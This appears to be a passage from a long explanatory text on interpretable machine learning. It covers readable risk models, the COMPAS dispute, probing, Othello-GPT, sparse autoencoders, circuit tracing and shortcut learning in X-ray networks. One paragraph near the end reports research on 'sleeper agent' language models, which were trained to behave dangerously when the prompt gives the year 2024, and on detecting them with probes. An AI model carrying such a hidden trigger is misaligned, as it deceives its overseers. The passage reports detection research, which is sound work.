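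The pneumonia model is a generalised additive model, which sums curves for its inputs. Suppose a similar model for stroke has a baseline of −3 in log-odds. Its age curve gives +0.2 at 60 and +1.1 at 80, and its blood-pressure curve gives +0.4 at a reading of 150. At that reading, a 60-year-old scores −3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = −2.4, a risk of about 8%, and an 80-year-old scores −1.5, about 18%. A doctor can check the age curve by itself because age adds the same amount to the score whatever the blood pressure. But if high blood pressure is especially dangerous in old age, the model needs a joint term for the two inputs to express this.

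Joint terms can make the model hard to read again. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular programs fit joint terms so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike restricts each joint term to a simple, possibly lopsided bump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted joint terms, so making the terms easier to read seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

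Prototype networks are meant for images. Rudin describes a design by Chen, Li and colleagues that adds a layer to the end of an image classifier. During training, this layer picks out parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, the network measures how closely each part resembles each prototype and chooses the species using a weighted sum of these similarities. A user can see the matching pairs of image parts, and the similarities between them are what the network uses to make its prediction.

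Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. They are much less readable than a rule list, though, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. A user can see that it matched two throats, but not whether it compared their colour, texture or lighting. Rudin makes much the same complaint about saliency maps.

### COMPAS and the three-rule model

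COMPAS, which American courts use, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the calculation secret. Rudin contrasts COMPAS with the three rules above.

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on records of 6,907 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They trained CORELS ten times, each time holding out a tenth of the people to test the resulting rule list. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is well within the variation between test groups. Both were wrong about a third of the people, which makes a weak case for using either. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker say they do not recommend using such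 a rule list, but they value it because anyone can see what it does and criticise it.

Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The lists use only age, sex and prior offences, so their disparity may arise because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Making the model readable did not remove the disparity, but it lets people debate whether prior offences should count so heavily.

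A judge must also weigh facts that are missing from the score. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. With a point system, a judge can see how many points age or a prior arrest adds and weigh the new charge on the same scale.

Rudin's description of COMPAS as having over 130 inputs needs correcting. She calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error (about 73% with 130 answers). Equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs, and that most of the rest measure a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker later accepted that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 variables. The counts of six and 26 may be compatible, because the published formula combines a few subscales that each use several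 answers. With 26 answers, the same error rate would affect about 23% of scores, which is still a lot when a score can keep someone in jail.

The equivant statement was a reply to *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which found that a simple linear formula could match COMPAS. The company suspected that the researchers had built and tested the formula on the same people, which would make it look better than it is. That objection doesn't apply to the CORELS comparison, but all the data in that comparison came from a single county.

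### The dispute over ProPublica's explanation

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, it fitted a formula to the scores, and in that formula being Black raised the score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the report used faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

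Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the secret calculation. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. That score often belonged to someone with no earlier record, so age alone should account for it. In the formula in the company's guide, each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount, so the lowest scores should have formed a straight line. Instead, they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

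ProPublica's formula had assumed that the effect of age followed a straight line. If that was wrong, some of the effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race, since the Black defendants were younger on average. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. They admit that they cannot verify this, because their data lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they had to assume that the score is a sum of separate terms. Northpointe answered that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues replied that it was an equation, and that a reporter might easily read it the same way they did.

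Outsiders fitted two different explanations to the same score and reached opposite conclusions about race. The company could have resolved the disagreement by publishing the calculation. The case supports Rudin's claim that an explanation can fit a model's outputs and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses, though nobody outside the company knows which explanation is wrong.

COMPAS is a weaker example against complex models because its main problem is secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Another of her examples is BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerous, and outsiders could not find out why.

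### How much accuracy readable models lose on tables

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but an interpretable additive model performed just as well. In her own work on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Most published comparisons use fixed datasets, so they leave out this benefit.

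Recent comparisons mostly find a small performance gap between black boxes and readable models, though the gap is large on some datasets. Selbæk and Hammer found an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of black box, 0.900 for an additive model without interaction terms and 0.883 for a linear model. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black boxes would rank about 17 more correctly than the additive model. An additive predictor rebuilt from the black boxes' SHAP scores reached 0.895, so fitting an additive model directly worked slightly better than extracting one from a black box.

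Some readable models even outperform black boxes on certain tasks. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explainable boosting machine, an additive model with joint terms, had a better average rank than XGBoost, a popular black box made of many decision trees, on tables where the task was to predict a number. The paper still describes an overall gap between readable models and black boxes.

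*XNNTab* (2025) shows the clearest failures of readable models. It compares models on seven datasets by F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect). On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358, but a decision tree reached 0.932, close to XGBoost's 0.974. A team that tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have wrongly concluded that it needed a black box.

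It is important to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 real datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties did not help predict which would do best. The paper did not include black boxes, but it cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), however, says that additive neural networks often lag behind XGBoost. The likely reason, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs.

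Readable models can also take more work to build. Rudin accepts this but argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed decision about someone's life. Newer tools may reduce the work. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network trained in advance that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The network is a black box, but a doctor only has to check the curves it produces.

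### Many equally accurate models

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why a simple model might match the accuracy of a complex one. This is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. When data are limited, many different models often fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to read. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform alike, but she presents this as a theory that still needs support.

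For example, in about seven of the ten CORELS runs, the program produced a list that predicts no new charge for a 24-year-old man with two prior offences. In the rest, the list has an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, which predicts that he will be charged again. The runs differed only in which tenth of the data the program left out.

Rudin regards this as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. A hospital could pick one that handles asthma in a way its doctors accept. But although the rule is a perfectly faithful explanation of the 24-year-old's result, he could fairly ask why the court used that list when another would have cleared him. With readable models, he could at least discover that the other list exists and read its rules.

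The theory also suggests that readable models should do well when the data leave a lot uncertain, because many models then predict about equally well. Reoffending is an example, since even the best predictions of it are often wrong. There may be fewer such ties when the input nearly settles the answer, as when identifying a bird's species from a clear photograph.

### Scans, language and driving

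Rudin's case is much weaker for images, language and driving, where no rule list or sum of curves comes close to the best neural networks. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, acknowledged that deep learning led in computer vision but said it had no edge on most other problems. Large language models have since taken a similar lead with text. Rudin and Carlson also claimed that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even in place of a deep network. For images, this claim depends on counting prototype networks as interpretable.

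Readable models struggle with images because a single pixel means very little. Rudin and Carlson show a logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from ones with one weight per pixel, and a reader can see from a picture of the weights that dark strokes at the left and right count towards zero. This works because the digits are centred. A tumour can be anywhere in a scan, so no pixel has a fixed meaning, and a network has to build up useful features over many layers. Concept bottleneck models are one compromise. They use a network to detect findings that doctors can name, then combine those findings in a readable way, but the detection itself remains hard to read.

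Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A hospital could still use a neural network to read scans if no interpretable model performed as well. The rule would mostly affect models that use tabular data, such as those behind risk scores for reoffending, credit and some medical decisions.

Someone would have to decide what counts as the same level of performance. An additive model with an AUC of 0.900 might or might not be close enough to a black box with 0.917, depending on how many patients the difference would harm and how many errors doctors would catch by reading the model. Rudin also offers a weaker rule that would require a company selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be easier to adopt, but a company has little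 reason to search hard for a model that would make its product unnecessary. Rudin complains that researchers already tune rival methods carelessly so that their own look better. For either rule to work, someone other than the seller would probably have to build the readable model.

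## How can people see what a network has learned about the world?

For some kinds of data, such as scans and text, no model that people can understand directly performs as well as a neural network. To find out what the network has learned, people have to look inside it, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. They record the network's activations, search for patterns that represent something in the world, and change those patterns to see whether the output changes.

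### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property of the input. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many labelled cases, saves the activation at one layer for each case, and trains the probe to predict the labels. The network's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, much like logistic regression. If a probe predicts the property well on new cases, that layer holds information about the property.

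The network may not use the information a probe finds. Asthma was an input to the pneumonia network, so a probe could almost certainly read it off the first layer, whether the network had learned the dangerous rule, the opposite rule or no rule about asthma. Barez and colleagues describe two other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A probe with layers of its own may also be flexible enough to compute the property itself, or to fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success with the real labels is weak evidence that the network represents the property.

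To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers change the activation. In amnesic probing, they delete whatever the linear probe was reading:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h is the activation, w is the probe's list of weights, h·w is the probe's reading, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and h̃ is the activation after removing the part the probe reads. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, h̃ is (0, 4). If the network's answers get worse when h̃ replaces h, the network was relying on something the probe was reading. If the answers stay the same, the network may still use the property, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

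Activation patching copies part of a network's activation from one run into another. A researcher could run the pneumonia network on a patient with asthma and on one without, copy the asthma part of the first activation into the second, and see whether the predicted risk falls.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of discs all over the board.

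Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules, and the model learned to predict the next square. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

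They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights, which is a sensible baseline because it preserves some information about the moves. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network, but about 26% on the random one.

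So the activations held the board, but the model might not have been using it. To find out, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They picked a square, such as E6, and computed which changes to the activation would make the probe report a black disc there instead of a white one. They made the changes in small steps:

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation, x′ the edited one, α the step size and L the probe's error measured against the altered board. They edited only the activations at the latest move, but at every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers also draw on activations that still hold the old board. The model's predictions shifted to fit the altered board, even though the list of moves was the same. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation helps cause the predictions. That seems right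 for Othello-GPT, since the edit was the only difference between the two runs.

The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents a disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. The pattern for "mine" therefore means "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's, so the signal for "black" cancels out across turns and a linear probe can't detect it. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked, and adding a fixed list of numbers to the activation was enough to control the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version. A probe can therefore do poorly just because the researcher tested for the wrong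 property.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and that the models had learned similar board features. This is good evidence that the first result was not specific to one network, though the edits are still better evidence that a model uses the board.

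Othello is an unusually easy case because researchers know what the true board looks like, but they have no complete list of the properties a network might represent when it processes a patient's record.

### Why one neuron stands for many things

A single unit, or neuron, in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the network has learned by inspecting neurons one at a time. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. They could do this by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons.

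Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It could use these directions, which are 120 degrees apart:

- asthma: (1, 0)
- pregnancy: (−0.5, 0.87)
- diabetes: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron changes with all three features, so it is hard to interpret alone. A later layer can still read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. For a patient with only asthma, the readings are 1 for asthma and −0.5 for the other two, and the network's nonlinear step can turn the negative readings into zeros. For a pregnant patient with asthma, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the asthma and pregnancy readings both drop to 0.5. Sharing neurons therefore does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold a very large number of directions that are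 almost at right angles, so the features interfere little with each other.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each to represent one thing, and some properties don't lie along a single direction. Some researchers try to keep neurons from responding to several things by forcing most of a network's weights to zero during training. This makes neurons easier to interpret and the pathways between them smaller, but the training is unstable and hard to scale up.

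### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features again. It learns to rebuild an activation out of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Training minimises the average, over a large collection of text, of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

- h is the activation at the chosen layer, a list of d numbers.
- E is the encoder, which turns h into z.
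- z is a longer list, usually several times d, with one number for the strength of each feature.
- D is the decoder. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild h.
- ‖h − D(z)‖² is the rebuilding error, the sum of the squared differences between h and the rebuilt version.
- ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths.
- λ is a positive number that sets how heavily training penalises the use of features.

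The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Penalizing the number of features in use would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making all the strengths tiny and the directions long.

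The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose one feature is present with a true strength of 10 and λ is 2. The value of z that minimises (10 − z)² + 2z is then 9. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

This process produces a set of unnamed directions. To label a feature, people or automated programs look at the passages where it is strongest and guess what they have in common. They can then test the guess by editing the feature. If the guess is right, removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's answers, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither edit should affect much else.

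Researchers have used autoencoders to extract millions of features from large language models, and many of these are easier to interpret than single neurons. But Barez and colleagues report several systematic faults. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features in its dictionary may never or almost never activate. Features also split as the dictionary grows. A feature for "bank" may split into separate features for investment banks and river banks, which is helpful, or into several that merely detect the word.

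Absorption is more worrying for safety. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for the word "short" already encodes its first letter. Suppose a hospital monitored a language model through a feature labelled "bleeding risk". That feature might stay at zero for patients on a particular blood thinner because a feature for the drug already encoded the risk, and the monitor would give no warning.

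The dictionary also depends on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, and rare ones vary most, which is a problem if the dangerous mistakes concern rare patients. As with the rule lists for defendants, many different dictionaries fit about equally well. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one approximate way of dividing up the activations, and to consider a probe or another method trained on labels when they already know which concept they want to find.

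With language models, researchers can also translate an activation into words. A model's last step turns its final activation into a score for each possible next word. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. This roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped there, but earlier layers may encode information differently. The newer Jacobian lens estimates how an activation tends to influence later outputs. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens works on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it can miss a concept that takes several.

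### Tracing a diagnosis

A list of active features still doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers at Anthropic developed for tracing these connections. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

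To trace one answer, a program swaps the MLPs for these features and draws a graph with arrows connecting the features to one another and to the output. An arrow's size is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. The sizes of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each earlier step contributed.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using 30 million features. In one simple case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

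The medical case was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

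The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that respond to it were active. In the graph, features for the patient's condition fed into the preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features then fed into features for further symptoms, including the two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, another possible diagnosis, were active at the same time.

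Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for preeclampsia's other symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation or an accurate probe, because the edit changed the answer as the graph had suggested. A doctor could also learn from the graph that the answer depended heavily on the pregnancy and only weakly on the liver tests.

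This is still a single textbook case, and the researchers warn against relying on such tools to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. They also traced three similar prompts. For a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, the graph led from the symptoms through meningitis to a question about a rash, as a doctor might hope. The graph for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles was less clear. The model suggested asking about chest pain, partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but his listed symptoms contributed only weakly to those features. Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to distinguish acute coronary syndrome from the other heart condition in question, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two.

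### What the graph leaves out

The graph describes a substitute for the model that doesn't match it very closely. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with features, the next word stayed the same for 50% of the prompts. They had left out the easiest words, so the figure for ordinary text might be higher.

For a single prompt, Lindsey and colleagues make the substitute match the original exactly by adding a correction at every layer. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. This match doesn't show that the substitute reaches its answer by the same steps, so the edits to the original model are better evidence. But in some other cases, they had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect, which suggests that the graph had captured only part of the mechanism.

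The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. It can show that information about blood pressure reached the preeclampsia features, but not why the model moved it there. The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, so researchers group the nodes by hand to make a readable diagram.

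The penalty that keeps features sparse may distort the graph further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small logical model whose true steps were known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that produced the same behaviour. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. This failure hides real steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the preeclampsia step, which the edit supports separately. But a direct arrow from a symptom to an answer could hide reasoning that a doctor would want to see.

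Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. An accident investigator can't choose which output to explain, so the failures on the other three-quarters matter a great deal. The researchers say the method has a significant chance of missing a dangerous computation, and that finding no problem should therefore reassure people only slightly.

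### Results on practical tasks

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads people to make useful decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. So far, it often hasn't met that standard. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on steering language models towards chosen behaviour, in which prompting or further training often worked better than editing a model's internal features. Many studies also use small models or look at a single predicted word, while a doctor using a language model would read several paragraphs. Most of the methods need access to the model's weights, so a hospital that rents a proprietary model can't apply them itself.

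Barez and colleagues report a test in which AI agents were asked to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only transcripts of its behaviour.

Probes have done better at detection, where it may not matter whether the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector from pairs of short exchanges that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one answered yes and the other no. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The detector separated the dangerous cases from the normal ones with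 an AUC above 0.99, although none of the exchanges contained the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. The researchers think it worked because the planted behaviour changed the activations a lot. A shortcut learned by accident, like the asthma rule, might change them much less.

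## Can engineers correct a mistaken feature once they have seen it?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold when the model is in use. The asthma rule was a shortcut, and an expert can remove it from the additive pneumonia model by redrawing a single curve. Neural networks that read chest X-rays also learn shortcuts, but they have no such curve. Engineers can instead let a doctor overwrite a named finding, penalise the network during training for using the wrong part of the image, delete a feature from its activations, or edit what its weights store. These repairs require the engineer to know very different things beforehand.

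### Networks that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital system in Indiana. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), but even the top of that range is below 0.931.

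Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, and the same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

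A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. Heat maps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But it didn't need the token. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average about 36 regions per image could each alone identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The network may have used differences in scanning or image compression.

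They tested whether a pneumonia network would use this by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changing only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Because the total number of cases stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

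The experiment also points to the simplest repair, balancing the training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. To do this, the engineer has to know that the hospital matters and have data from enough sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

Early in the pandemic, that kind of balance was often impossible. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied how several research groups had built their COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

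The networks did well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, likewise did worse on images from the other collections. The team built and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so this was probably not an accident of one training run.

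DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcuts in three ways. First, they used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, and the image edges. Next, they trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into images that looked like positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

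Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners of a negative image raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, but they are better evidence than the saliency maps, because a map can highlight an edge that the network hardly uses.

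### Overwriting a named finding

A concept bottleneck model predicts the diagnosis only from the scores that a network gives to named findings, so a doctor can change the prediction by correcting a score. Suppose the formula for heart failure is

log-odds = −2 + 3 × fluid + 1 × enlarged heart

and the network gives a patient 0.9 for fluid in the lungs and 0.5 for an enlarged heart. The log-odds are −2 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, a risk of 77%. If a radiologist sees that the supposed fluid is a fold in the patient's gown, she can set that score to 0. The log-odds drop to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. This corrects the prediction for one patient, but the network's weights stay the same, so it may make the same mistake with the next gown.

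Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models first predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then graded the arthritis from 0 to 3. One way to train them is to minimise

error in the grade + λ × error in the findings

where λ sets how closely the scores must match what radiologists recorded. The typical error in the grade was 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species the bottleneck cost some accuracy: it got 19.9% of the birds wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

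Correcting two of the ten knee findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a doctor, made the corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded findings. Koh and colleagues say that only careful studies with people could show whether a radiologist and a model together do better than either alone. Radiologists also have limited time, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for these models, points out that the value of a correction depends on which findings and cases people check.

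The engineer has to know in advance which findings matter and have them labelled in the training images. Reading the findings from an ordinary network after training works less well. When Koh and colleagues did this with linear probes, the typical error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show how to change one finding inside the network without changing others.

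### When a score means more than its name

Corrections work only if each score measures the finding it is named after. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 instead of 1, training gave so much weight to the grade that the scores matched the findings less closely. Replacing the scores with the true findings then made the grades slightly worse.

A related fault is leakage, in which a score carries information besides the finding it is named after. In the heart failure example, suppose the network gives fluid a score of 0.9 in images from one hospital and 0.7 in images from another, although the patients have equally clear signs of fluid. The hospital then affects the predicted risk even though it isn't one of the listed findings. With a heart score of 0.5 in both cases, the risk is 77% at the first hospital and 65% at the second, although a doctor would read both fluid scores as "fluid present".

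The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) reports that researchers have found concept bottleneck models learning extra features unrelated to the intended concepts. One remedy it describes reduces this leakage by estimating how uncertain the network is about each concept.

Bottlenecks can still make shortcuts less harmful. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong. The bottleneck model did better but still got 48.2% wrong. It helped that many species share a wing colour, so the model saw each colour against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the data change.

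The same shortcut can also arise one step earlier, when the network scores fluid. If most patients with fluid had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, the network could learn to detect the machine instead of the fluid. Its fluid score would still look accurate on any test set with the same pattern, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

If an engineer can point to the part of an image that shouldn't matter, the training program can discourage the network from using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed minimising

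L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term penalises wrong answers. For image n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k.
- The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked pixel j of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the gradient from saliency maps.
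- The third term keeps the weights θ small, a common precaution against fitting noise.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

One method lets engineers mark parts of an image as irrelevant when they train a network. It was tested on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant matched the 96% that the same kind of network reached on digits without squares.

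Engineers may not need to mark every image, which would take a lot of work. On a set of simple coloured images, marking about 5% was enough to make the network switch to a different rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 marked images, about 0.2% of the set, were enough.

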